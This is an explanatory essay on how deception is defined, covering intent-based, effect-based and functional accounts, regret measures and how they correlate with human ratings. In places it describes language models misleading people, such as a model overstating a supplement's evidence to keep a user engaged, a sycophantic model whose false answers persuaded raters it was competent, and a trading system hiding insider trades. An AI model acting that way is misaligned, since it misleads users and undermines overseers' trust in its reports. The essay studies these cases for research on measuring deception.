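# Modelling intent in formal definitions of deception and testing them against human judgements

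## What is the difference between misleading someone and intending to mislead them?

Deception, in the dictionary sense, means causing someone to believe something false. Philosophers disagree about its exact meaning, and AI researchers have begun to define it mathematically. They want to measure how often language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) deceive people, and to train the models to do so less. Some of these definitions depend only on how a message affects the person who receives it. Others also require that the sender intended that effect.

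Take a house sale. A seller tells a buyer that the house is on a quiet street, and it is not. Suppose she knows about the traffic, wants the sale, and says "quiet" so that he will believe it, and he does. That is *intended misleading*: the speaker causes a false belief that the speaker does not hold, and causing it was part of the reason for acting. ("Speaker" here covers anyone who sends a message or acts, and "listener" anyone whose beliefs may change as a result.)

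A different seller might have seen the street only on Sunday mornings and sincerely think it is quiet. If she tells the buyer so, she still leaves him with a false belief, but this is *mistaken misleading* because she believes it too. If she says "not quiet" over a bad phone line and he hears "quiet", this is *inadvertent misleading*, because she knows the truth and causes a false belief without aiming to. If she tells the same lie as before to a buyer who has already heard the lorries from the front step, he doesn't believe her, and the lie is a *failed attempt*.

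| Case | Seller believes the street is quiet | Seller speaks so that the buyer will believe it is quiet | Buyer ends up believing it is quiet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intended misleading | no | yes | yes |
| Mistaken misleading | yes | yes | yes |
| Inadvertent misleading | no | no | yes |
| Failed attempt | no | yes | no |

Every other row differs from intended misleading in exactly one column, and in a different column each time. A definition that covers only intended misleading therefore needs a condition for each column, because without any one of them it would cover one more kind of seller.

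Checking whether the seller's words are true cannot replace checking these conditions. On the bad phone line, she said something true and the buyer still formed a false belief, while the mistaken seller said something false in good faith.

### Two ways of not meaning to

The mistaken seller and the misheard one both mislead the buyer unintentionally, but for different reasons. The mistaken seller wants the buyer to believe that the street is quiet, and he does, but she doesn't realise that this is false. The misheard seller knows the truth about the street and never intended the buyer to believe that it is quiet.

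Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023) make the same point with two examples in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*. In the first, a tennis umpire whose view of the ball is 99% accurate sincerely but wrongly calls it in. The umpire intentionally causes the player to believe that the ball was in, so a condition about intention does not rule the case out. The definition needs a separate condition, that the speaker does not believe the false claim. In the second, one submarine honestly signals the location of a minefield to another, but noise garbles the signal. The sender knows where the mines are, so the belief condition does not rule this case out, but the intention condition does, because the sender did not intentionally cause the false belief.

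It seems better to ask about the speaker's aim and the speaker's own belief separately. A single condition requiring the speaker to aim at the listener's being *wrong* would exclude the mistaken seller, who doesn't want the buyer to be wrong about anything, but it would probably exclude the ordinary liar as well. The seller who knows about the traffic wants the buyer to think the street is quiet because that sells the house. She would be just as happy if the street really were quiet, so she tolerates the belief's being false rather than aiming at it.

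Philosophers use these words a little differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives an example of inadvertent deceiving. Steffi tells Paul that there is a talk on "Lewis and the Christians" on Friday. She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul, who hears her correctly, thinks she means C. S. Lewis. Many philosophers would not call this deceiving, and use "mislead" for causing false beliefs with or without intent. Others allow that people can deceive by accident. In these uses, both "deceive" and "mislead" imply that someone comes to hold a false belief, whereas a lie that nobody believes is still a lie. The seller in the failed attempt has therefore lied to the buyer without deceiving him.

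### Why the difference matters for language models

One can usually ask around about a human seller, but a language model's sentence is often the only evidence available, and very different processes can produce the same sentence. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, imagine a model that tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model may lack accurate information and make a plausible-sounding guess. It may have access to mixed or negative evidence but agree with the user's apparent view because its training rewarded agreement. Or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that would be served if the user thought well of the supplement. The guess resembles mistaken misleading, and the engagement-seeking claim resembles intended misleading. The trained agreement is closest to inadvertent misleading,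 though nothing garbled the message.

Shi and colleagues count all three as deception because their definition covers any output that systematically produces or maintains false beliefs. They treat how goal-directed the output is as a further question to investigate. Theirs is an *effect-based definition*, which refers only to changes in the listener's beliefs, choices or rewards. Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024) give another in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*. They model a speaker, Sam, selling a house to a listener, Luca, and score Sam's messages by *regret*, which is how much worse Luca does after the message than he would by acting on his prior beliefs.

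An *intent-based definition* also requires that the speaker intend to mislead. Shkolnikov (2026) argues for this requirement in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, using the example of a machine that tosses two coins. One coin decides whether the machine will trade on insider information, and the other decides whether it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, the machine trades and does not admit it, which looks exactly like a cover-up. But nothing in the machine chose the false report for its effect on the user's beliefs. This would still be true if the coins were biased to make that result more frequent.

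An effect-based definition treats a seller who knowingly misleads a buyer, one who is mistaken and one who is misheard as the same, and it does not count failed attempts to mislead. Whether that is a defect depends on the definition's purpose. A buyer misled into buying a home next to a main road has lost the same amount whichever seller he dealt with. But someone deciding whether to trust the seller again, or how to retrain a model, has reason to distinguish the cases.

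Can a definition of deception include intention precisely enough to use in calculations, and does including it bring the definition closer to what people call deceptive? Even if the first is possible, including intention may not bring the definition closer, since people might care mostly about the harm.

### Belief, utility and policy

Work on the first question borrows its vocabulary from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice.

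A *belief* in these models is usually a probability. Say the buyer starts out thinking it a toss-up whether the street is quiet, so that his prior belief is 0.5. When he hears "quiet", he raises the figure by an amount that depends on how far he trusts the seller. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, assume a naive listener who takes any stated fact to be true with some fixed high probability. If that probability is 0.9, the undecided buyer moves from 0.5 to 0.9. A buyer who had noticed some traffic and started at 0.2 would move only to about 0.69:

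(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69

When beliefs are expressed as probabilities, the difference between misleading this second buyer and failing to do so is a matter of degree. The seller's own belief is also a matter of degree. Suppose she thinks the street is as likely to be noisy as quiet, but says "quiet" to get the sale. She isn't mistaken in the sense above, because she doesn't believe what she is saying. If the street is in fact noisy and the buyer believes her, she counts as having misled the buyer intentionally.

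*Utility* is a number for how good an outcome is from an agent's point of view. Suppose the seller gets 10 units for a sale and loses 1 for telling a lie, perhaps for discomfort or the risk of trouble later. She thinks the buyer will believe whatever she says, and that he will buy with probability 0.6 if he believes the street is quiet and 0.2 if he knows it is noisy. Her *expected utility*, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 for lying and 0.2 × 10 = 2 for telling the truth, so she will lie if she maximises expected utility.

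The numbers can also help define intention. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) represents an agent's state of mind with a probability for each way the world might work and a utility for each way it might turn out. Roughly, the paper holds that an agent intended an outcome if she would have acted differently had her action made no difference to that outcome. Applied to the example, this *counterfactual test of intention* asks whether the seller would still lie if the buyer were going to think the street quiet whatever she said. She would not, because the lie would lower her utility by 1 unit and gain her nothing. His belief was therefore part of her reason for speaking.

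If the buyer tells a friend over dinner about the lovely quiet street, the friend is misled too. The seller may have foreseen this, but she would have told the same lie if the buyer had no friends. The friend's false belief is a *side effect*, an outcome that an agent causes, perhaps knowingly, but that was no part of the agent's reason for acting. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner illustrate this with the trolley problem, in which someone diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a track where it kills one. The agent causes and foresees that death, but aims to save the five.

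A *policy* is a rule that determines an agent's decisions from what the agent observes. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) defines it in a general form, in which the policy gives the probability of each option at each decision, given the available information. An honest seller's policy is to say "quiet" on quiet streets and "noisy" on noisy ones. Another seller's policy is to say "quiet" every time. On a quiet street both sellers say the same thing, so distinguishing their policies requires knowing what each would have said on a noisy street.

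Whether a lie works also depends on the listener's beliefs about the speaker's policy, which may be wrong. If the buyer knows that this seller says "quiet" about every house, his belief stays at 0.5 when she says it. Her lie succeeds because he instead thinks that what she says depends on the facts.

### Causal diagrams

A causal diagram shows the variables in a situation as nodes, with an arrow from each cause to its effects. When the situation involves a choice, researchers use three kinds of node: decision nodes for what the agent chooses, utility nodes for what the agent wants, and chance nodes for the rest. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who is deciding whether to water his lawn. He cares about how green the grass is, which depends on the weather and the sprinkler. Before deciding, he can see the forecast and whether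 the newspaper has arrived. The forecast is useful to him because it also depends on the weather. The newspaper has no such link to the grass, so he can ignore it. He would like to control the weather too, but he can't, because no arrow runs from the sprinkler to the weather.

In the diagram of the house sale, the street noise is a chance node that the seller observes before she decides what to say. An arrow runs from her statement to the buyer's belief, from his belief to his decision to buy, and from that decision to her utility. An effect can be part of her reason for acting only if it lies on a path from her decision to something she wants. The buyer's belief lies on such a path, but his friend's belief does not, because no arrow leads from it back to the sale. Whether the seller actually aimed at an effect on the path depends on the probabilities and utilities, which the diagram doesn't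 show.

The two kinds of unintended misleading also have different diagrams. In Ward and colleagues' diagram of the umpire, an unreliable observation stands between the ball and the umpire, while in the diagram of the submarines it stands between the signal and its receiver. The mistaken seller's case matches the umpire diagram because the fault comes before her decision, whereas for the seller on the bad phone line the fault comes after the decision.

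### Correlation with human ratings

To test a formula for deception against human judgement, researchers usually show people a set of conversations, ask them to rate how deceptive the speaker was on a scale from 1 to 5, and check whether the ratings correlate with the formula's scores for the same conversations. Abdulhai and colleagues did this in 2024 with 50 people, each of whom rated ten scenarios in each of three settings. Their 2025 study used 20 raters and 60 dialogues.

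Agreement between the formula's scores and human ratings is normally measured with a Pearson correlation, a number between −1 and 1. If each conversation is plotted as a point, with the formula's score on one axis and the human rating on the other, the correlation is 1 when the points fall exactly on a rising straight line, −1 when they fall exactly on a falling one, and 0 when there is no straight-line trend. The 2025 study reports a correlation of 0.788 for its *belief misalignment* score, which is how much further the listener's beliefs are from the truth after a conversation than before it. Squaring that correlation shows that a straight-line prediction from the score accounts for about 62% of the variation in human ratings, which is a lot for human judgements but leaves more than a third unexplained.

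*Agreement with raters* is a convenient name for this, but correlation is weaker than agreement. In an example from *A Critical Review of Ultra-Short-Term Heart Rate Variability Norms Research*, one heart monitor always reads ten beats per minute higher than another, so their readings have a perfect correlation of 1 but never agree. The difference is mostly harmless for deception scores, because nobody expects a formula's output to be on the same 1-to-5 scale that people use.

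The choice of conversations is a bigger problem. If every false belief in the set comes from a seller who knows the truth and wants the sale, formulas with and without a term for intention will rank the conversations in much the same order, and both can correlate well with the ratings. Finding out which formula is closer to what people mean by "deceptive" would also require conversations with sellers who are mistaken, sellers whose buyers mishear them, and liars whom nobody believes.

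## Does deceiving someone require intending to?

Philosophers were arguing about cases like the mistaken seller and the misheard seller long before anyone studied deception in chatbots, and they still disagree about whether either seller deceives the buyer. They disagree partly about how to use the word "deceive". But each side can also point to cases that the other handles badly, and the same cases cause problems for definitions written for AI.

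### The traditional definition

James Edwin Mahon, in his entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that the dictionary sense of deceiving, causing a false belief, is too broad. What he calls the traditional definition is narrower: to deceive someone is to cause them, intentionally, to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. (The label can confuse, because Abdulhai and colleagues call the dictionary sense the traditional one.)

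Faulkner illustrates the complaint about breadth with a white object that looks red in a certain light. Anyone who believes it is red has formed a false belief from its appearance, so in the dictionary sense the appearance has deceived them, although nobody did anything. The dictionary sense also makes the mistaken seller a deceiver. Linsky, van Horne, Faulkner and Carson all reject that result because they hold that deceiving, like lying, is intentional.

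The philosophers Don Fallis and Peter Lewis explain what role intention plays in an account of deception. Such an account has to separate deceptive signals from those that mislead by accident, and requiring an intention to mislead does this. Anyone who drops that requirement must find another way to exclude accidental cases, or accept that people deceive whenever they are sincerely wrong and others believe them.

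Defenders of the traditional definition have also had to revise it. Suppose Michael has no opinion about whether a bridge is safe but persuades Gertrude that it is, and it isn't. The traditional definition doesn't count this as deception, because Michael doesn't believe the bridge is dangerous. Carson's version does, because it requires only that the deceiver not believe the claim. Linsky and others add a condition about how the deceiver causes the false belief. If Andrew makes Ben believe in English vampires by operating on his brain, he hasn't deceived Ben, but he would have if he had convinced Ben with a book of fake evidence.

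### Causing, sustaining and failing to correct

Most examples of deception involve someone acquiring a new false belief, but Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan (1977) distinguished eight kinds of deception. In *positive* deception the victim gains or keeps a false belief, and in *negative* deception the victim loses a true belief or never gets it. The deceiver may cause any of these four outcomes (deception by *commission*) or let it happen (deception by *omission*). All eight kinds could occur in the house sale.

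| What happens to the buyer | The seller causes it | The seller lets it happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| He gains a false belief | She tells him the street is quiet | She says nothing while a neighbour tells him it is quiet |
| He keeps a false belief | He hears a rumble, and she blames temporary roadworks | He says he assumes it is quiet, and she doesn't correct him |
| He loses a true belief | She distracts him until he forgets a friend's warning about lorries | She watches her children distract him until he forgets it |
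| He never gains a true belief | She hides the council's noise survey | She doesn't mention the survey |

Mahon doubts that the bottom two rows describe deception. A buyer who never learns about the survey is ignorant rather than mistaken. Chisholm and Feehan concede that Augustine and Aquinas did not call hiding the truth deception.

Measures that compare beliefs before and after a conversation can miss the case in the second row. Chisholm and Feehan count a seller as sustaining a false belief if the buyer would have given it up if not for what she did. Suppose he arrives 90% sure that the street is quiet, hears the rumble, accepts her story about roadworks and leaves 90% sure. Belief misalignment, which is one such measure, would be zero. Detecting the seller's influence requires comparing his final belief with the one he would have reached without her.

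Chisholm and Feehan also think that people can deceive unintentionally in any of the eight ways. This is easier to accept for the ways at the top left of the table than for those at the bottom right. Every passer-by who fails to mention the traffic lets the buyer carry on without a true belief, and it would be strange to call them all deceivers. Perhaps "letting" implies that the passer-by knew something or owed the buyer the information, but then the definition again depends on the person's mind or duties. Speech raises a similar problem. A teacher who gives beginners a simplified picture of the atom leaves them with some false beliefs and probably knows it, but isn't deceiving them in any ordinary sense. The more ways of affecting a listener a definition covers, the more it seems to need intention, or something like it, to exclude innocent cases.

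### Benefit to the sender

Biologists can't use the traditional definition for most of the animals they study. Female *Photuris* fireflies copy the mating flashes of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. Biologists call this deception, though it is hard to believe that a firefly intends to cause a false belief.

Brian Skyrms (2010) offered a definition that does without intentions. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, set it out using signalling games. These are mathematical models in which a sender observes the state of the world and chooses a signal, a receiver sees only the signal and chooses an action, and each gets a payoff that depends on the state and the action. The information that a signal *m* carries about a state *q* is

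I(m, q) = log₂ (P(q | m) / P(q))

This is positive if the signal makes the state more probable, negative if less probable, and zero if it makes no difference. A signal carries misinformation if it raises the probability of a state that doesn't obtain or lowers the probability of the state that does.

Suppose half the houses for sale in a town are on quiet streets, and 90% of the houses that sellers describe as quiet are on quiet streets. When a seller describes a house on a noisy street as quiet, the word is misinformation in two ways. It raises the probability of the false state, "quiet", from 0.5 to 0.9, which is log₂(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.85 bits, and it lowers the probability of the true state, "noisy", from 0.5 to 0.1, which is log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ −2.32 bits.

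An honest mistake can carry the same misinformation as a lie, so Skyrms also requires that senders systematically gain from sending the signal and that receivers systematically lose. He measures both against what each would have got if the receiver had responded in the way that was best for him given the true state. If the buyer had known about the traffic, he would have offered less or gone elsewhere. Because he hears "quiet", he pays the full price, so the seller does better than this baseline and the buyer does worse. Some later accounts keep the sender's gain but drop the receiver's loss. Fallis and Lewis explain why a systematic gain can replace intention in the definition. If misleading signals keep benefiting senders, something such as natural selection reinforces them, and the receiver's error is no longer a fluke.

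The formula has an odd consequence when applied to people. If one agent handles every house sale in town and always says "quiet", but half her houses are on noisy streets, the probability of a quiet street given her word is still 0.5. Her word therefore carries log₂(0.5/0.5) = 0 bits. By this measure there is no misinformation and hence no deception, however many newcomers believe her. This is because Skyrms's probabilities describe how often signals and states occur together in the world. Jonathan Birch's rival account (2019) uses the receiver's probabilities, which would count the newcomers' false beliefs.

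### Function in place of intention

Artiga and Paternotte want a definition that distinguishes deception from error and also fits the cases that scientists and ordinary speakers already call deception. The traditional definition distinguishes deception from error but excludes the fireflies. They think that definitions based on benefit also exclude some cases, because people sometimes tell lies that hurt themselves. In an experiment by Erat and Gneezy, a non-negligible fraction of participants would tell a lie that hurt them a little and helped someone else a lot. Deception doesn't always hurt the receiver, either. A chimpanzee named Yeroen, who had hurt his hand in a fight with a rival, limped only when the rival was around, and it isn't clear that the rival would have gained anything by attacking him again.

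The argument against requiring that deception benefit the sender depends mostly on human lies. Artiga and Paternotte could not find a real animal whose deception harms the deceiver, so they invented some, such as a monkey that warns its group of one predator by giving the alarm for another, at some risk to itself. A biologist could keep the sender-benefit requirement for animals and leave human lies to a separate theory. But Artiga and Paternotte want a single definition for both, partly because it is often hard to tell whether a primate intends to deceive.

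Their own definition replaces both intention and benefit with *function*. Something is deceptive if its function is to cause misinformation, or to stop the target from learning something, and it succeeds in doing so. They use "function" to mean the effect that explains why a thing exists. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but they exist because of the pumping. An artefact exists because of what its designer intended it to do, so a deliberate lie has a misleading function because the liar designed it to mislead. The firefly's flash has one because natural selection favoured it.

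A capuchin monkey that gives a predator alarm because it wrongly thinks a predator is near misinforms the group but doesn't deceive it. Alarm calls exist because of the times they were accurate. Capuchins also give alarms when there is no predator, which distracts dominant monkeys from food. These calls sound the same as the mistaken ones, but they are explained by the distraction they cause.

Krstić (2024), in *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception*, applies this to people. He separates being *deceitful*, which requires an intention to mislead, from being *deceptive*, which requires only that the behaviour have the function of misleading. One example is a middle-aged television presenter who wears make-up to look younger because he thinks it is part of the job. The make-up works by giving viewers a false impression of his age, though he may never have thought of it that way. Another example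 is the women of Renaissance Venice who widened their pupils with belladonna, a poisonous plant extract. On one hypothesis, wide pupils attract men because they are a sign of arousal. The women could not have known this. They thought large pupils were beautiful, so they meant to attract men but did not intend to give a false impression of arousal.

Krstić does not defend the dictionary sense. The philosopher Alfred Mele had argued that a father who mistakenly tells his son the wrong place to look for the keys has deceived him unintentionally. Mele based this on phrases like "unless I am deceived", where "deceived" means "mistaken". Krstić replies that the father only made a mistake, since the function of sincerely reporting a belief is not to mislead. In a later book, *Deception and Self-Deception* (2025), he uses the functional account to explain how people deceive themselves. Self-deception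 is paradoxical if it means intentionally making oneself believe something one already knows to be false.

The examples are open to objections. The presenter could probably work out that he was misleading people if he thought about it, and a defender of the traditional view might say that he half intends it. That objection doesn't apply to the Venetian women, but their example depends on the hypothesis about pupils, and their admirers may not have *believed* anything about arousal, rather than just finding them attractive. Krstić anticipates the charge that he uses his theory to classify the cases and then uses the cases to support the theory. He answers that other accounts of biological deception classify them in the same way. That may reassure someone choosing between those accounts, but none of them requires intention, so it shouldn't persuade someone who thinks that human deception requires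 it.

### What Tarsney and Dung use for AI

People disagree about whether language models have intentions, which is a further reason to leave intention out when defining deception for them. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, adds that even if everyone agreed that a model had beliefs and intentions, it would be hard to tell which ones. But his main reason is practical, which is that a system that can persuade voters to back an authoritarian politician is dangerous whatever its beliefs or intentions, if any.

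Tarsney calls a statement deceptive with respect to a question if it tends to move the listener's beliefs about that question further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal conditions", where she has seen all the relevant information available to humanity, for instance on the public internet, and has had enough time to think about it. He doesn't assume that she thinks well. He also avoids comparing her beliefs with the truth or with what the evidence supports, partly because someone would have to decide what is true or what the evidence supports, and partly because such a standard might permit deception for the listener's own good. For example, it might allow a system to hide evidence about a vaccine's side effects so that people reach the justified conclusion that vaccines are generally safe.

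Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that the street is quiet, and would settle on 30% after reading everything available. A statement that raises his estimate to 90% is deceptive. A statement that lowers it to 5% is also deceptive, even though it moves him in the right direction, because 5% is further from 30% than 50% is. Since the definition is about what a statement *tends* to do, it can also cover a lie that one suspicious buyer ignores, if the lie would sway buyers like him in general.

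The definition can give the wrong result when only the speaker knows a relevant fact. Suppose only the seller knows that the council rerouted lorries past the house yesterday. All the public information still suggests a quiet street, so her lie moves the buyer towards the belief he would endorse under semi-ideal conditions, while an honest warning would move him away from it. Under the definition, the warning seems deceptive and the lie doesn't, unless her own words count as available information. The same could happen when a language model reports what it did during a task and there is no public record to check.

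Dung (2025), in *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, stays closer to intention. To be capable of deception, on his account, a system must at least be able to produce false beliefs in others to achieve its own goals. Thormann, in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, explains that Dung uses "goals" in a thin sense, in which a system has a goal if attributing one helps to explain or predict its behaviour, whether or not anything inside the system uses a goal to select actions. Dung then compares the systems that meet this minimum on skillfulness, learning, deceptive inclination, explicitness and situational awareness. He argues that this is more useful than a yes-or-no answer because all five dimensions are relevant to how risky a system is and researchers can study them empirically.

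Similar wordings are common in AI research. Park and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception as systematically producing false beliefs as a means to some outcome other than the truth, and add that a system can do this without literally having beliefs or goals. A later survey, also called *AI Deception* (2025), borrows from the study of animal signals and refers to outcomes that benefit the system. Tarsney thinks phrases like "as a means" arguably reintroduce intention, and that the idea of benefit is no easier to apply, because it is unclear what would count as good for an AI system.

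### The mistaken seller and the unplanned signal

The mistaken seller, who has seen the street only on Sundays and sincerely calls it quiet, is the obvious test for definitions of deception that don't require intent. Definitions that do require it can be tested with a signal that reliably misleads people although nobody planned it. Suppose an estate agency uses software that tries out phrases in its listings and keeps the ones that bring in the most offers. The software settles on "peaceful setting" for houses on main roads, because other agencies use the phrase mostly for quiet streets and readers assume that these streets are quiet too. Nobody at the agency has noticed, and the software has no model of what readers believe.

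| Account | Does the mistaken seller deceive? | Does the software's listing deceive? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Traditional definition | No | No |
| Dictionary sense | Yes | Yes |
| Skyrms's sender benefit | Only if such mistakes systematically pay | Yes |
| Function (Artiga and Paternotte; Krstić) | No | Yes |
| Tarsney | Yes, if public information reveals the traffic | Yes, on the same condition |
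| Dung | Yes, if read literally | Yes, if a goal helps to explain what the software does |

The first column is a problem for Tarsney and Dung. The seller says "quiet" because it will help her sell the house if the buyer believes it. That belief is false, so she seems to have produced a false belief to achieve her goal. Thormann raises a similar case against both. However, Tarsney intends his standard for AI statements to be stricter than the one for people, and Dung is describing a capacity and accepts that beliefs matter more in systems that have them.

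The second column is awkward for the traditional definition. The phrase is in the listing because buyers misunderstand it, and it will mislead the next buyer too, whereas a crackle on a phone line misleads by accident. A traditionalist can say that the listing misleads people without deceiving them, but that puts the software in the same category as the bad phone line, and a buyer would want to treat the two very differently. If the owner works out why the phrase is so effective and leaves it up, however, she is intentionally letting buyers form a false belief, which is Chisholm and Feehan's deception by omission.

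The functional account seems to give the most sensible pair of answers of those in the table. Its drawback is that a behaviour's function depends on its history. For example, a language model might agree with its users because training rewarded agreement. If the people giving feedback rewarded it because they enjoyed being agreed with, its function is to please. If they rewarded it because false answers convinced them that the model was competent, then misleading them is part of what explains the behaviour. A transcript would look the same in both cases. But developers can keep records of training, and nobody has a comparable record of a model's intentions, so function may be easier to investigate than intention.

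### Blame and harm

Some of the dispute disappears once the purpose of a definition is clear. Tarsney wants to protect listeners, and he allows that debates about mental states may matter for other purposes, such as deciding whether a system is blameworthy. Auditors have much the same aim. The audit method in *ASSERT* (2026) treats deception as a material misrepresentation, judged against the facts supplied for scoring, and leaves out intent because it can't be identified from a transcript. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, also use a definition without intent. They acknowledge that it is broader than the definition ordinarily applied to people, and that the definitional questions they set aside still matter for deciding who should bear responsibility for harms.

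If the aim is to prevent harm, it makes sense to begin with the listener. Harm can include more than lost money. Fehige and Wessels argue in *Deception and the Desires That Speak against It* that people want not to have false beliefs for its own sake, so a false belief can be part of the harm as well as a cause of it. On this view, a buyer who was misinformed about the street but paid a fair price may still have a complaint. Regret would not capture that complaint, because it compares outcomes.

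The traditional definition is an appealing but incomplete guide to assigning blame. The seller who visited only on Sundays could perhaps have checked on a weekday, and people blame each other for carelessness. Krstić thinks people can be culpable for deception they didn't intend, though he would excuse the Venetian women, who had no way of knowing. Blame seems to depend on both what the speaker intended and what she should have known.

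Even when the two aims are separated, intent still matters for preventing harm, because prevention involves prediction. The mistaken seller will stop saying "quiet" once someone tells her about the weekday lorries. Telling the liar will change nothing, since she already knows. The software will keep using its phrase until someone changes what it rewards. Someone who wants to protect the next buyer therefore needs to know which of the three misled this one. Tarsney himself suggests that a system that intends to deceive might do so in a wider range of circumstances than one that doesn't.

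Finding out what people ordinarily mean by "deceptive" takes experiments, because a formal definition doesn't settle it. When people rate a conversation between a buyer and a seller, one person may be thinking about how badly the buyer did and another about whether they would trust the seller again. They could give the same conversation different scores even if both understood it.

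## How can deception be measured by its effect on the listener alone?

A buyer who believes a seller's lie about the traffic ends up with a false belief about the street, and may also buy a house he doesn't want. Either effect can be used to measure deception, whatever the seller intended. In 2024 Abdulhai and colleagues proposed a formula that covers both. A year later, two of them and new co-authors proposed a simpler measure based only on beliefs. Both groups compared their scores with human ratings.

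Abdulhai and colleagues give several reasons not to measure deception by counting false statements, although counting would be easier. Some omissions are unavoidable, because nobody can mention every fact about a house. A true statement can also mislead, and a false one can bring a badly informed listener closer to the truth. The 2025 study gives an example of each. In the first, a seller truthfully says that a house has many bathrooms, and the buyer wrongly infers that it has many bedrooms. In the second, a seller lies that a small house is big, and the buyer correctly infers that it has plenty of bedrooms. Counting false statements would classify the second seller as deceptive but not the first, although only the first buyer is worse informed about what he needs.

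### The communication model

The 2024 formula is part of a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of an agent that makes a series of decisions without seeing everything that matters. At each step the agent acts, the state of the world changes with some probability, and the agent receives a reward and an observation that may reveal only part of the new state. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

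In the communication version, the agent is the speaker, and the state has three parts: the facts about the house, the listener's beliefs about those facts, and the listener's assumptions about how the speaker decides what to say. The speaker's actions are messages, which change the listener's beliefs but not the house. The speaker then sees what the listener does, and her reward depends on it. The process is partially observed because she generally can't see his beliefs or how far he trusts her.

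In a single exchange, Sam, the seller, knows the facts and tells Luca, the buyer, about some of them. Luca updates his beliefs and takes the action that now has the highest expected reward, such as signing up for a showing or staying at home. Abdulhai and colleagues think it reasonable to assume a "naïve" listener who doesn't suspect deception, even where this is inaccurate.

The model includes Sam's reward, which represents what Sam wants. Their measure of deception leaves it out and uses only Luca's.

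### Regret

In slightly simplified notation, the printed formula is

Regret = Σₜ E[r(s, aₜ) | Luca acts on bₜ] − Σₜ E[r(s, aₜ) | Luca acts on b₀]

Here *s* is the true state, *aₜ* is Luca's action at step *t*, and *r* is his reward. His beliefs are *b₀* before Sam says anything and *bₜ* at step *t*. E is the expected value, and Σ sums over the steps. The first sum is what Luca gets after listening to Sam, and the second is what he would have got by acting on his prior beliefs throughout.

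In the text beside the formula, a speaker is deceptive if regret is positive, altruistic if it is negative and neutral if it is zero, but the printed formula gives regret the opposite sign. If listening to Sam makes Luca worse off, the first sum is smaller than the second, so the regret is negative. Swapping the two sums makes the formula match the text.

Suppose a buyer gains 4 units from buying a house if the street is quiet and loses 6 if it is noisy, while walking away gives him 0. He will buy if he thinks the chance of quiet is above 0.6. He starts with a belief of 0.5, so without the seller he would walk away. She says "quiet", his belief rises to 0.9, and he buys, expecting to gain 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 6 = 3. The street is noisy, so he loses 6. His regret is the payoff from walking away minus the payoff from buying, or 0 − (−6) = 6.

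Now suppose his belief starts at 0.8, so he would have bought the house anyway. The same lie raises it to about 0.97, and he buys and loses the same 6 units, but his regret is zero. The lie made his beliefs worse without changing what he did.

The choice of reward therefore matters, and Abdulhai and colleagues allow *r* to be anything the listener cares about. If *r* is the value of his decision, the formula gives what they call *task regret*, which is zero for the second buyer. If *r* is the accuracy of his beliefs, it gives *belief regret*, which is positive for both buyers.

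Regret also depends on the baseline with which the listener's result is compared. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) studies games in which one player can reason about the other's thinking but not the other way round. In one game, only the first player knows which of two sets of payoffs applies. The second has to infer it from her moves, so she can mislead him by bluffing. The paper's version of regret compares the victim's result with that of an agent who can see through the bluff. By that standard, the buyer who arrived at 0.8 has lost 6 units, because he would have walked away if he had recognised the lie.

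Using the buyer's prior beliefs as the baseline shows whether he would have done better to skip the conversation. But it misses cases where the seller confirms a mistake the buyer had already made, which Chisholm and Feehan would count as deception. Using a listener who sees through the lie as the baseline detects these cases, but someone has to specify how much that listener would work out.

### Fifty people and three scenarios

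Abdulhai and colleagues tested regret against human judgement in three scenarios: a house sale, a nutritionist advising a patient, and small talk between two colleagues. Their formal model chose the speaker's messages, and a language model put them into ordinary English. Fifty raters judged 1,500 interactions in all, 500 for each scenario. The researchers also had three language models judge deceptiveness. The table gives each measure's correlation with the human ratings.

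| Measure | House sale | Nutrition | Small talk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Combined regret | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Belief regret | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Task regret | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4's judgement | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| LLaMA's judgement | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Google Bard's judgement | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Belief regret matches human judgements better than task regret does in all three scenarios, so raters seem to have responded more to what the listener came to believe than to what he lost as a result. The language models did badly, but they date from 2023, so their results are a poor guide to how current models would do.

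The combined score is a weighted mixture of task and belief regret. The researchers used regression to find the weights that best predicted the ratings. Their extended abstract doesn't mention testing the mixture on held-out ratings. This matters because a mixture fitted by ordinary regression always correlates with the ratings at least as well as the better measure alone on the same data, even if the other measure has no predictive value.

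Still, the guaranteed part of the gain is probably small. With 500 ratings per scenario, adding a worthless ingredient would raise the squared correlation by about 0.002 on average, whereas the observed rises are about 0.04, 0.07 and 0.09. Ratings from the same person aren't independent, so these figures are less reliable, but chance seems unlikely to explain the whole difference. A held-out test would be more useful for checking whether weights fitted to one kind of conversation also work for another.

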